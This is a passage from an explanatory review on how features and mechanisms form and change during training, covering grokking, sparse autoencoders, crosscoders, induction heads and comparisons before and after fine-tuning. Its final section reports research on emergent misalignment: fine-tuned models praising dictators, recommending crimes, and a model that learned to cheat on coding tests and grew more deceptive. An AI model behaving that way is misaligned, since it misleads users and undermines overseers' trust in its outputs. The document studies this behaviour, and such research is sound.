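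Once the researchers knew the key frequencies, they could look for them in earlier checkpoints. They defined two progress measures. Restricted loss is the loss when they keep only the key frequencies in the output. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when they remove only those frequencies. A network that has only memorised its examples should hardly need the key frequencies, so its excluded loss should be low.

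For the first 1,400 epochs, excluded loss fell along with training loss, as expected from memorisation. From then until epoch 9,400, training and test loss stayed flat, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall. The network was increasingly using rotation to answer its training examples while still failing on new ones. Test loss dropped suddenly only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, when weight decay removed the memorised answers. Test accuracy therefore jumped after the new mechanism had already formed. Comparing the accuracy of the checkpoints at epochs 2,000 and 9,000 would have shown almost no difference.

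### Competing circuits

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue that a network can replace a mechanism that already fits its training data because two mechanisms, or circuits, compete. Even when every training answer is right, the network can lower its loss by making those answers more confident, which usually takes larger weights. Weight decay penalises large weights, so training favours the more efficient circuit, meaning the one that reaches a given confidence with smaller weights.

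A memorising circuit becomes less efficient as the dataset grows because it has to store each additional example, while a circuit that computes the general rule needs nothing extra. Suppose that, at a given confidence, memorising takes 2 units of squared weight per example and the general rule takes 3,000 units in total. The two are equal at 1,500 examples, the critical dataset size. Above that size, training eventually favours the rule. If the network also learns the rule more slowly than it memorises, the result is grokking.

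The researchers tested predictions from this account. To isolate memorisation, they trained networks on random labels. As predicted, these networks needed larger weights to reach the same confidence as the dataset grew, while networks that relied almost entirely on rotation did not. The account also predicted that near the critical dataset size, a network might end up using both circuits. Of 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, at least six finished with middling test accuracy, such as 83%.

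Varma and colleagues tested another prediction by taking a network that had learned all the sums and training it further on a small subset of them. When the subset was below a critical size, accuracy on the remaining sums fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero, which they call ungrokking. The critical size was the same for every strength of weight decay they tried, as the theory had predicted. They also found ungrokking on many other tasks.

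Ungrokking matters for recursive training because it shows that a general mechanism can disappear when a second round of training starts from inherited weights and uses fewer examples, even if those examples are all correct and familiar. Training accuracy doesn't reveal the loss, since either circuit can answer the training examples. This experiment did not use model output as training data, but such output may also leave out some cases.

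The theory depends on weight decay, but Power and colleagues saw their million-step delay without it. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete. They suspect that gradient descent also favors efficient circuits, though less strongly than weight decay does, which would fit the finding that grokking is slower with less weight decay.

### One task, several algorithms

The trigonometric identities require the network to multiply numbers that depend on its inputs, which attention makes possible. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens without it by training two transformers on addition modulo 59, one standard and one with its attention held constant. Both reached perfect accuracy. The researchers concluded that the standard network used the rotation method, which they call the clock, and that the other used a method they call the pizza.

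The pizza method averages the two points instead of adding their angles. In the 12-number example, the average of the points for 4 and 11 is (0.18, 0.18). Its direction is 45 degrees, and doubling that gives 90 degrees, the position of 3. The average for 1 and 2 has the same direction but lies 0.97 from the centre instead of 0.26. For 0 and 6, which are opposite each other, the average falls exactly on the centre and has no direction at all. If w is the angle between successive numbers, the scores for an answer c are

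clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor makes the pizza algorithm's confidence depend on the distance between the inputs. For each circle in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores and the clock formula about 75%. This network got only 32.8% of sums right with a single circle but 91.4% with three, because each circle can handle input pairs that another cannot.

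Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention gradually. Networks with weak attention showed the signature of the pizza algorithm, and those with strong attention showed the signature of the clock algorithm, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed stronger attention to switch to the clock. Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer networks arranged their numbers in circles, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. All these networks had perfect test accuracy. A developer who makes the next model wider might therefore change its mechanism without seeing any difference in test accuracy.

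Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that the clock and the pizza are different algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, they studied all the neurons that share a frequency as one group. In both kinds of network, including trained models that Zhong and colleagues had published, the group's activations formed the same flat disc, and two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance. They also prove that the clock's geometry cannot arise under certain conditions, which their networks nearly always met. A third design, which receives the two numbers side by side instead of adding their representations, did differ. Its activations formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut, and needed four dimensions. Their analysis builds on *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), which proposes a single abstract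 algorithm for networks that look different neuron by neuron.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) corrects a similar impression about multiplication by showing that networks trained to multiply modulo a prime also use a few clear frequencies. These appear when the numbers are arranged by exponent. Earlier analyses had arranged them in the order that suits addition and found that the networks used all the frequencies, which made multiplication seem to need a different and messier algorithm. Ordering by exponent works because, when the modulus is prime, every non-zero number is a power of one particular number, so multiplying numbers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so 2 × 4 is 3⁶, which equals 1.

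An apparent difference between two versions of a model can come from the coordinates the analyst chose. Networks with the same algorithm may also use different frequencies. The constant-attention network of Zhong and colleagues used frequencies 3, 17 and 44, so a measure built around those could miss the same mechanism in another network.

### The same picture from two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that give almost exactly the same output for every possible input. Each takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so each network draws one picture, here a skull. The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors picked the pictures they liked from a set of 15, and the software mutated the networks behind them to produce the next set. Kumar and colleagues rewrote this network in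 ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then gave the same architecture new random weights and trained it by SGD to reproduce the skull.

The only input is a position, so the researchers could also display each hidden neuron's activity as a picture. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. Changing a single weight might open the mouth or close one eye. The copy shows no left-right symmetry in any of the 12 layers before the output, and changing any weight distorts the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the copy's organisation fractured, because it splits one regularity into separate pieces, and entangled, because things that should vary independently affect one another.

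The experiment is also a single step of recursive training, since all the copy's training data came from the bred network. The copy had the same architecture as the bred network and reproduced its behaviour completely, but its internal organisation was different. Kumar and colleagues expect such differences to matter in later training, which also works by changing weights.

Kumar and colleagues also checked whether the copy might be just as orderly in some other set of coordinates, a possibility raised by the mistake about multiplication. They looked at an alternative set and changed the weights in random directions, which does not depend on the choice of coordinates. Only the bred network produced meaningful variations of the skull.

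The implications for larger models are less clear. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that this is a toy domain, but they point out that the picture represents everything the network can do, so its closest equivalent is a language model's entire behaviour. However, the copy saw every pixel in training and could reach a near-perfect result without using the symmetry. The modular addition networks, which had to answer sums they had not seen, did find a compact rule when they had enough data. The skull networks also differ in more than the use of SGD, because people guided the first one through many intermediate pictures while it was still growing. Kumar and colleagues do not claim that SGD always produces fractured representations.

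Their evidence from language models includes trials of GPT-3, which added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly three times out of three but got the same sum wrong for chickens, ducks and geese. This shows that GPT-3 behaved inconsistently, but the cause could be something other than separate counting mechanisms. They note that such errors become rarer in larger models, but argue that the internal problem could persist even when the errors disappear.

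### Abilities that fade and stages of development

A language model can often answer a question either from its prompt or from its weights. If the prompt pairs an unfamiliar symbol with a label and later repeats the symbol, the model can copy the label, which is an example of in-context learning. If the pair was common in the training data, the model can instead recall the label. Singh and colleagues (2023) studied transformers on artificial data and found that in-context learning can be temporary. According to Barez and colleagues, it emerged and then gave way to memorised answers while the training loss was still falling.

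This is the reverse of grokking, in which a general method replaces memorised answers. Varma and colleagues report that in-context learning lasted when Singh and colleagues used weight decay. They suggest, but did not test, the same explanation as for grokking, which is that copying from the prompt should be the more efficient circuit when there is a lot of data, because it works for any symbol. Whatever the explanation, a model can lose abilities it had earlier in training even while its loss falls.

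Researchers can use the LLC, the complexity measure from singular learning theory, to detect such changes without knowing the mechanism in advance. Hoogland and colleagues estimated it throughout the training of small transformers. Barez and colleagues report that the estimates changed direction or pace when known developmental events occurred, such as attention heads taking on specialised roles. But a single number for the whole network cannot show which part has changed.

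Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore refined the LLC in two ways, which Barez and colleagues also describe, and applied both to a two-layer attention-only transformer. The weight-refined version disturbs the weights of only one attention head. The data-refined version measures the resulting rise in loss on a chosen kind of text, such as computer code. During training, the LLC curves for different heads moved apart, and heads with the same function ended up with similar values and similarly shaped curves.

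The analysis also revealed a previously undocumented circuit. Some heads specialised in multigrams, common sequences of tokens that may have gaps, as in "neither … nor". Heads with high coefficients tended to memorise more of these sequences, and those with low coefficients to follow simple rules such as matching brackets. On code, disturbing the multigram heads in the first layer raised the loss much less than disturbing the induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. The method could be useful for a new version of a model because researchers need not specify what kind of head to look for. However, it requires a lot of computation and has so far worked only on toy models.

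### Attempts to predict a change in advance

Nanda and colleagues could calculate restricted loss for epoch 5,000 only because they already knew which frequencies the network would use at the end. They write that they have no general way to predict when a transition will happen. Barez and colleagues find that nearly all evidence for internal early-warning signs, including that from the LLC, is retrospective in this way. To make a real forecast, researchers have to choose a measure before the run. They also have to apply it to networks that never make the transition to learn how often it gives a false alarm.

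Several papers from 2026 look for signals that do not depend on the finished mechanism. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) uses how sharply the loss curves in directions away from the main path of training. In Xu's earlier experiments on modular arithmetic, this curvature began to rise steeply 600 to 1,600 steps before the network generalised. Grokking did not occur when Xu suppressed movement in those directions, but increasing the curvature did not make it happen sooner. *ILDR* (2026) argues that the total size of the weights usually falls too late to be a warning, and proposes measuring how cleanly a network's activations separate the different answers.

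*Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) tests whether measures like restricted and excluded loss give any advance signal on a different task. The researchers could calculate these measures because the correct answers form a known checkerboard pattern. People rarely have such an exact description of what a language model is about to learn. All four runs in the test clearly grokked, so it cannot show how often the same signal appears in runs that never generalise.

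*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) makes the most ambitious claim, that emergence can be predicted in individual training runs before it happens. Its forecasts come with margins of error and limits on false alarms, and the researchers preregistered a blind test. Earlier work used settings such as batch size to predict when induction heads form, but those predictions are the same for every random seed. Here the researchers tried to predict the differences between seeds. One of their candidate signals, based on the spectrum of a network's internals, failed when they tried to confirm it, which illustrates why a test on fresh runs is necessary. The paper appeared in September 2026, so other groups have had little time to repeat the work.

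Even a reliable method for forecasting grokking might not work for language models. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied trained on the same 3,830 examples thousands of times before it generalised, whereas a language model sees most of its training text only once or a few times. Barez and colleagues add that dataset size and weight decay also differ, and that no study has yet shown that the quantitative results carry over. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) reports producing grokking with images, language and molecules, and eliminating it from arithmetic tasks, so the long delay before generalisation depends on the setup as well as the task.

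Varma and colleagues expect the efficiency of circuits and the speed at which they are learned to matter in realistic models too. But their explanation of the sudden jump requires one efficient group of circuits that is learned slowly and one inefficient group that is learned quickly, with nothing in between. A language model needs many circuits for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and other tasks, and these probably vary widely in both efficiency and learning speed. If so, general mechanisms could still replace memorised answers, but at many different times rather than in a single jump that could be forecast.

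## Observation of pretraining checkpoints: how features form, drift and settle in language models

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Developers have published checkpoints from this stage for a few open models, and researchers use them to follow features as they form. Pythia, the model family that most of these studies use, includes 154 checkpoints of each model, from step 0 to step 143,000. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, says in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* that companies rarely share intermediate checkpoints, even when they give some access to a model's internals. Researchers get to see more than one training run of a large model even less often.

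These studies follow ordinary pretraining and involve no recursion. But researchers comparing two checkpoints must work out whether a feature in one is the same as a feature in the other, as they must when comparing a model with its successor.

### The matching problem

Suppose a researcher fits one SAE to the checkpoint from step 10,000 and another to the checkpoint from step 20,000. If latent 512 in the first SAE activates on legal citations, latent 512 in the second may activate on something unrelated, because an SAE's latents have no natural order. The researcher has to search the second SAE for a latent with a similar direction, usually by comparing cosine similarities. The cosine similarity of two directions of length 1 is their dot product, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles.

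If a researcher matches each latent to the most similar one in the other dictionary, two latents can end up with the same partner. Suppose latent A has similarities of 0.9 with X and 0.8 with Y, and latent B has similarities of 0.85 with X and 0.1 with Y. Both are closest to X. Pairing A with X leaves B with Y, for a total of 1.0, but pairing A with Y and B with X gives 1.65. A standard procedure called the Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, even for dictionaries with thousands of latents.

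Even a good matching method helps little if the two SAEs learned different latents. To test for this, Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the same layer of the finished Pythia-160M. Both SAEs saw the same text in the same order, so only their random starting weights differed. A latent counted as shared if matching by input weights and matching by output directions gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. Only 42% of latents were shared. When they trained nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in each still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. For a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B, the shared fraction was 30%.

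A researcher who fitted a fresh SAE to each checkpoint could therefore conclude that more than half the features had disappeared even if the model had not changed. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap between SAEs fell with larger dictionaries and rose with longer training. SAEs that keep only the k strongest latents overlapped less than SAEs that penalise the sum of the strengths. Earlier studies of small SAEs of the second kind had found more than 90% of latents in common. Some unshared latents are still meaningful. One activated on abbreviated country names in United States Supreme Court citations, while its nearest partner in the other SAE activated on fragments inside longer words.

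In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 to examine which latents recur. For each latent in one SAE, they calculated the share of the other 95 that contained a latent with a similarity of 0.7 or more. The average was about 75%, but few latents were near it. Many had a match in nearly every other SAE, while a smaller group had matches in almost none. The overlap may be higher than on Pythia-160M partly because the dictionaries were half the size.

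Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing random sets of stable latents damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing sets of unstable latents four times as large. They used larger sets of unstable latents because these activate less often. The unstable latents responded mostly to surface details such as word fragments and punctuation. Their directions also filled a smaller part of activation space, and this part was much the same from one SAE to the next. Each SAE seems to divide this shared region differently, much as one can draw many pairs of axes on the same plane. It may therefore make sense to follow stable latents individually across checkpoints, and unstable ones only as a group.

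### Starting each SAE from the one before

One way to keep the numbering consistent is to start each checkpoint's SAE from the trained SAE for the previous checkpoint instead of from random weights. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called SAE-Track that does this, then trains each SAE briefly on the new activations. Latent 512 therefore starts with its old direction and only has to adjust. For Pythia-410M, the first SAE needed 300 million tokens of text, and each later one needed 5 or 15 million.

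The method relies on activations changing slowly. At each training step, the weights move by the learning rate η times the gradient. If the gradient's length never exceeds G, and a change of size 1 in the weights moves the activation by at most L, then one step moves the activation by at most ηLG. Most Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the limit on how far the activation can move between neighbouring checkpoints is 1,000 times as large. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that real training may depart from this idealized description.

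The researchers found features for specific tokens, such as "century", from the first checkpoint, when the weights were still random. These features can exist before training because even a random network gives each token its own activation. Features for broader concepts, such as user authentication in computer code, formed later. To measure how features formed, the researchers took the 25 inputs that activated each latent most strongly at the end of training. At every earlier checkpoint, they calculated how similar the model's activations for those inputs were to one another, and subtracted the similarity for random inputs. For most concept features, this score stayed low, rose gradually and then levelled off. Like restricted loss in the modular addition experiments, the score can be calculated only after training, because it depends on what the model has learned by the end.

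The direction of a feature often kept drifting after its meaning had settled, when its latent was already activating on the same kind of text from one checkpoint to the next. Directions became fully stable only late in training. If the same thing happens between rounds of recursive training, an old probe may no longer match a feature's direction even though the feature's meaning hasn't changed.

SAE-Track might create some of the continuity it detects, because an SAE that inherits a latent may keep it where a new SAE would have learned a different one. Xu and colleagues checked this by running the chain backwards from the final checkpoint, and the overall pattern was the same. But the backward chain also inherits latents at every link, so the check can't fully rule this out. Some latents did change what they responded to. One responded at first to every use of the word "firm", including "a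 firm mattress", but by the end almost only to companies. The researchers present SAE-Track as a tool for studying training and warn against relying on it to track individual features strictly.

### One dictionary for many checkpoints

A crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns a single set of latents for several checkpoints at once. It reads the same token's activation at every checkpoint, combines these activations into one list of strengths f, and then rebuilds each activation from that shared list:

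f = ReLU(Σ_c E_c a_c + b)

â_c = D_c f + b_c

Here a_c is the activation at checkpoint c, and the sum runs over all the checkpoints. Each checkpoint has its own encoding matrix E_c and its own dictionary D_c. Latent i therefore has one strength, fᵢ, but a separate direction d_{i,c} at each checkpoint. Training minimises

L = Σ_c ‖a_c − â_c‖² + λ Σ_c Σᵢ fᵢ ‖d_{i,c}‖

The first part is the reconstruction error, summed over the checkpoints. The second is the sparsity penalty, which multiplies each strength by the length of the latent's direction. In an ordinary SAE all directions have length 1, but here the lengths can vary, and researchers use them to trace a feature's history. Suppose a latent has strength 2 on some token, and its direction has length 0 at the first checkpoint, 0.5 at the second and 1 at the third. It contributes nothing to the first reconstruction, a vector of length 1 to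 the second and a vector of length 2 to the third. If the feature does not exist at the first checkpoint, any length above zero would increase both the error and the penalty, so training pushes the length towards zero.

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders with up to 98,304 latents on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M, and a smaller one on Pythia-6.9B. Their crosscoders use refined versions of ReLU and the penalty but work on the same principle. To check whether length measures a feature's strength, they trained separate probes at each checkpoint to predict when a latent would be active. The longer a latent's direction vector, the lower the probe's error, with an average correlation of −0.87. Broadly, in both models, some features existed at step 0, dipped and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded, while most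 others began to form around step 1,000.

The loss falls steeply well before step 1,000. Ge and colleagues attribute this early progress to simple statistics, since the models had by then closely approximated the true frequencies of single tokens and token pairs. Sparse features began to form in large numbers only after that. Features that respond to the previous token mostly appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000, while most of those that depend on longer context appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the complexity of 100 features, and those it rated more complex tended to peak later, although the correlation was modest (0.31).

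Around step 1,000, most features also turned to a direction nearly at right angles to their old one, so a probe trained before the change would pick up almost no signal after it. They then rotated slowly and stayed noticeably similar to their new direction until the end of training. Most features were present at more than 60% of the 32 checkpoints. Only 21 checkpoints date from step 1,000 or later, so a feature that formed at that point must have survived nearly to the end of training to exceed 60%.

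The early upheaval resembles the unstable period that Frankle and colleagues found in image classifiers, and it is another reason to expect successors with inherited weights to be easier to track. But Ge and colleagues studied only one family of models. Crosscoders also need more compute as the number of checkpoints grows, and they can make an old feature look new, which matters most when comparing a model before and after fine-tuning.

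### Induction heads

The best-known change during pretraining is the formation of induction heads, attention heads that continue repeated text. If a passage contains an unusual surname made up of the tokens "Kow" and "alski", a model with an induction head can use that earlier occurrence to predict "alski" when "Kow" appears again.

In an ordinary transformer the mechanism needs two layers, because one head uses the output of another. A head in an earlier layer first copies information about each token to the position after it, so the activation at "alski" also encodes that "Kow" came before. When "Kow" appears again, the induction head, in a later layer, attends to the position after the earlier "Kow" and makes the token there, "alski", more likely as the next token.

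Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, used two scores to track in-context learning and induction heads during training. The in-context learning score is the model's loss on the 500th token of a text minus its loss on the 50th. If the losses are 2.6 and 3.0, the score is −0.4, meaning that the extra context helps. The prefix matching score is the average share of a head's attention that falls on the token an induction head should attend to, measured on repeated random sequences. In a short period early in training, some heads acquired high prefix matching scores while the in-context learning score improved sharply. One-layer models showed no such change.

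To test whether the two changes were causally linked or only happened at the same time, the researchers changed the architecture. An attention head finds relevant positions by comparing a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token. In the "smeared key" design, each key mixes a token's own key with that of the token before it. A head can then directly find positions that follow "Kow", so the mechanism needs only one layer. A one-layer model with smeared keys went through the transition, while an ordinary one-layer model with the same training did not. A two-layer model with smeared keys went through it earlier than an ordinary one.

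The change therefore came earlier when the mechanism was easier to form, which is much better evidence than the timing alone. But smeared keys could also help other mechanisms that use the previous token, and Olsson and colleagues treat their evidence for large models as mainly correlational. The order Ge and colleagues observed also fits, since previous-token features appeared before induction features. The timing is harder to reconcile. In large models the transition comes 1% to 2% of the way through training, which in Pythia would be roughly between steps 1,400 and 2,900, but most induction features appeared after step 10,000. The general operation may form first and features for particular kinds of repetition later, but the two studies measured different things in different models.

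### When an ability stays and its parts change

The components behind an ability may still change after a model acquires it. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) studied this with subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after a plural subject. They trained crosscoders on sets of three checkpoints from models with about a billion parameters. For each latent, they estimated how much setting it to zero would reduce the model's preference for the correct verb, then calculated how that effect was divided among the three checkpoints.

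Pythia-1B's score on this test rose from near chance to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training, then stayed level until training ended at 286 billion, but the features it relied on kept changing. A latent for prepositions had 99% of its effect at the final checkpoint and almost none at 4 billion tokens. Detectors for grammatical categories became more important than before, and detectors for specific word fragments less so. BLOOM, a multilingual model, at first had many features for individual languages and later shared more features across languages, especially those in Latin script. Bayazit and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients, which does not strictly establish causation, and the labels depended partly on human judgement.

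Ge and colleagues saw a similar turnover in Pythia-160M with sentences like "The teachers near the desk are". Features for plural nouns formed first, followed by features for phrases such as "near the desk". Three of these phrase features were each the largest contributor to the right answer at a different point in training.

Attention heads change roles too. Tigges and colleagues (2024) traced the circuits for several simple tasks through the training of Pythia models of different sizes. Individual heads dropped out of the circuits and others took over their function, but the overall algorithm stayed much the same. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) studied heads that encode a task from examples in the prompt, and found that many begin as induction heads. Anyone who tracks an ability by monitoring a particular head could therefore find that the head's function has changed later in training, even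 though the model still has the ability.

Other features seem to matter for a while and then vanish. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) reports that models learn some useful features while the loss is flat or falling slowly, before it drops sharply. Many of these features were no longer detectable in the models with the largest training budgets, perhaps because those models represented the same information in another way. A structure may also persist after it stops being useful. Saphra calls such structures vestigial and gives the example of neurons in image classifiers that respond strongly to a single class, such as cats. The classifiers got better when researchers prevented these neurons from forming, even though the neurons look essential.

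### Information that the output does not yet show

Researchers often date an ability by when the model starts giving right answers, but the answers also depend on the readout, the last matrix in the network. The readout has one row w for each token in the vocabulary, and the model scores each token by the dot product of its row with the final activation h. A score can therefore change because either h or w has changed.

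Suppose the second number in the final activation h encodes whether the subject is plural, and h is (0, 2) for a plural subject. If the readout's row for "are" minus its row for "is" equals (1, 0), the two verbs get the same score. If later training changes that difference to (0, 1), "are" scores 2 higher, even though h is the same. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of delay in real models. In Pythia-6.9B at step 512, a probe on the final activation could tell singular from plural subjects almost perfectly, while the model's choice of verb was still at chance. Replacing the readout with one from any other intermediate checkpoint did not help. Probes given only the prompt's tokens also stayed near chance, so the information had to come from the model's processing.

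To see when the readout changes, He and colleagues adapted the crosscoder to weights. They replaced activations with each token's row of the readout weights at 32 checkpoints, so they could fit the dictionary without running text through the model. In three Pythia models, the readout reorganised most between step 512 and about step 1,600, or 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training. Ge and colleagues' turning point in the middle layers, at step 1,000, falls in the same window. Reorganisation in OLMo-2-7B peaked at a similar stage, but He and colleagues could not distinguish that peak from chance.

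They then trained 31-million-parameter models that differed only in the readout's learning rate. The typical readout feature peaked at step 128 with a quarter of the normal rate, step 64 with the normal rate, and step 32 with four times the normal rate. The final losses were nearly the same. Each setting had only one run, and the readout makes up a much larger share of such small models than of large ones. Still, the experiment shows that a training setting can change when an ability becomes visible without much effect on how good the model eventually gets. Some internal measures also depend on the readout. He and colleagues point out that Tigges and colleagues scored attention heads through it, so an early change in a head's score could come from the head or the readout.

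### Are sudden abilities an artefact of the metric?

Researchers have reported many abilities that seem to appear abruptly as models get larger or train for longer. Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) argued that the metric often produces the jump. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, the test accepts it only if all ten are right, and errors are independent. If p is the accuracy on each token, the model passes with probability p¹⁰:

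| Accuracy per token | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

When a metric gives no partial credit, steady improvement on single tokens looks like a long failure followed by a rapid rise. Scoring the same models with partial credit would produce a smoother curve.

This explains many curves, but not every abrupt change. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as a difference between losses, which has no pass/fail threshold, and still found a sharp transition. A smooth average can also hide sudden changes. If a model learns 50 skills, each in a single jump but at different times, its average loss falls in 50 small steps and looks almost continuous. Kangaslahti and colleagues (2025) developed POLCA to find such cases. According to Bayazit and colleagues, it analyses patterns in the training loss to reveal hidden transitions shared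 by groups of similar examples.

A jump in a score can therefore come from a strict metric, and a smooth loss curve can hide real jumps. In studies that looked at features directly, Xu and colleagues found that most formed gradually, whereas Ge and colleagues found that some appeared abruptly and others took a long time. Both findings depend on how often the developers saved the model. After step 1,000, Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so a change that takes 300 steps would look instantaneous. He and colleagues' results imply that even a continuous output score can rise when only the readout has changed, so better output metrics would not be enough to show whether the features changed.

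### What repeats from one model to the next

Features seem to form at fairly regular times, which gives some hope of predicting when they will form in a new model. Van der Wal and colleagues (2025) trained five small Pythia models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine new random seeds each. Most of the fifty runs, including the originals, developed in a very similar way, though there were a few outliers. Saphra is more cautious about what similar runs can show. She thinks small events early in training can push a model in a direction from which it never recovers, and that this variation affects how it generalises.

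Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed that models' representations converge as the models become more capable, even between models trained on text and models trained on images. They called this the "platonic representation hypothesis". One way to test it is to find each input's 10 nearest neighbours in two models and measure the fraction they share, so 4 shared neighbours give a score of 0.4. Gröger and colleagues (2026) found that the size of the networks can inflate such similarity scores. After they corrected for chance, most of the convergence in overall geometry disappeared, though the inputs' close neighbours still overlapped to some extent between models.

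Even if an earlier and a later model agreed completely on which inputs are neighbours, a probe trained on the earlier one could fail on the later one, because rotating the activations changes the directions the probe reads but leaves every input's neighbours the same. Convergence would help most with tools that compare relations between inputs. Convergence may also depend on the training data. Models that each train on text from their predecessors might converge because they inherit the same errors, and a similarity score alone could not distinguish this from convergence on an accurate picture of the world.

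Developers would also like to know which abilities a larger model will have before they train it. Snell and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned smaller models on tasks the models could not yet do. Fine-tuned models begin to succeed at a smaller scale than models that only get examples in the prompt. By varying the amount of fine-tuning data, the researchers estimated the scale at which the ability would appear without fine-tuning, and in some cases their forecast held for models with up to four times as much training compute. This method predicts accuracy on tasks that someone has already chosen, but not the features behind an ability or abilities that nobody has thought to test.

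Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, used SAEs to find clear thresholds in training time and model size at which features for particular concepts appeared, but they did so by examining existing models. He and colleagues suggest that probes might improve forecasts, because the outputs of a small or briefly trained model can understate what its activations already encode. A probe on its own would have the opposite problem, predicting an ability before the model could express it. They propose testing whether forecasts improve when researchers combine probes with the model's own answers and its answers under other checkpoints' readouts.

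## Comparisons before and after fine-tuning: telling a new feature from an old one that moved

Pretraining checkpoints come from one long run with one objective, whereas fine-tuning changes the data and often the objective. In some studies of fine-tuning, the model trains on answers it generated, as it would in recursive training.

### A narrow lesson with broad effects

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. The resulting model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to programming, which they called emergent misalignment. The rate depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives Betley and colleagues' figures as 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to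 48 questions they had chosen in advance.

In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues kept the flawed code but changed the requests so that the code was for a security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared. So the flawed code alone can't explain the misalignment, and the intentions implied by the examples seem to have mattered. But the contrast may not hold in every model. When Nadaf fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same two kinds of data, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned after the insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% after the educational version.

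In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the effect well beyond code. They had GPT-4o write thousands of questions in eight areas, such as health, law and car maintenance, and answer them correctly, subtly wrongly or obviously wrongly. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on its own wrong answers. A model fine-tuned on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ten quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. Data written by people, including some with natural mistakes, caused hardly any misalignment as long as the model stayed coherent.

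Wang and colleagues also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. The model became broadly misaligned even though it received only a score for each attempt. It sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona in its written reasoning. Because a score carries so little information, the researchers suspect that the training drew on a representation the model already had.

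### Persona features and a shared direction

Wang and colleagues looked for that representation by comparing activations before and after fine-tuning, a method called model diffing. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's activations for pretraining text. They then applied it unchanged to both versions of the model, so they didn't have to match latents between two SAEs.

They ran both versions on 44 test questions, ranked the latents by how much their average activation had risen, and steered the original model with each of the top 1,000. They looked for latents that made the original model misaligned when added and the fine-tuned models less misaligned when subtracted, while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent. They chose the ten with the strongest effects. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona" latent, responded to passages in which morally dubious characters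 speak and to prompts meant to get around a model's safety training by asking it to play a character. Several others responded to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

These latents suggest an explanation. During pretraining, a model learns to continue text by many kinds of speakers, including malicious ones. Malicious speakers are more likely to give bad medical advice, so fine-tuning on such advice can lower the loss by making the malicious persona more active. That persona also affects the model's answers on other subjects.

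In the models that Wang and colleagues examined, the rise in the toxic persona latent's activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. The latent was already clearly more active when only 5% of the training answers were bad and the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad answers for health advice and 75% for code. The latent was also more active in a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on coding tests. That model also scored zero on the misalignment questions, but it had become more deceptive on other tests.

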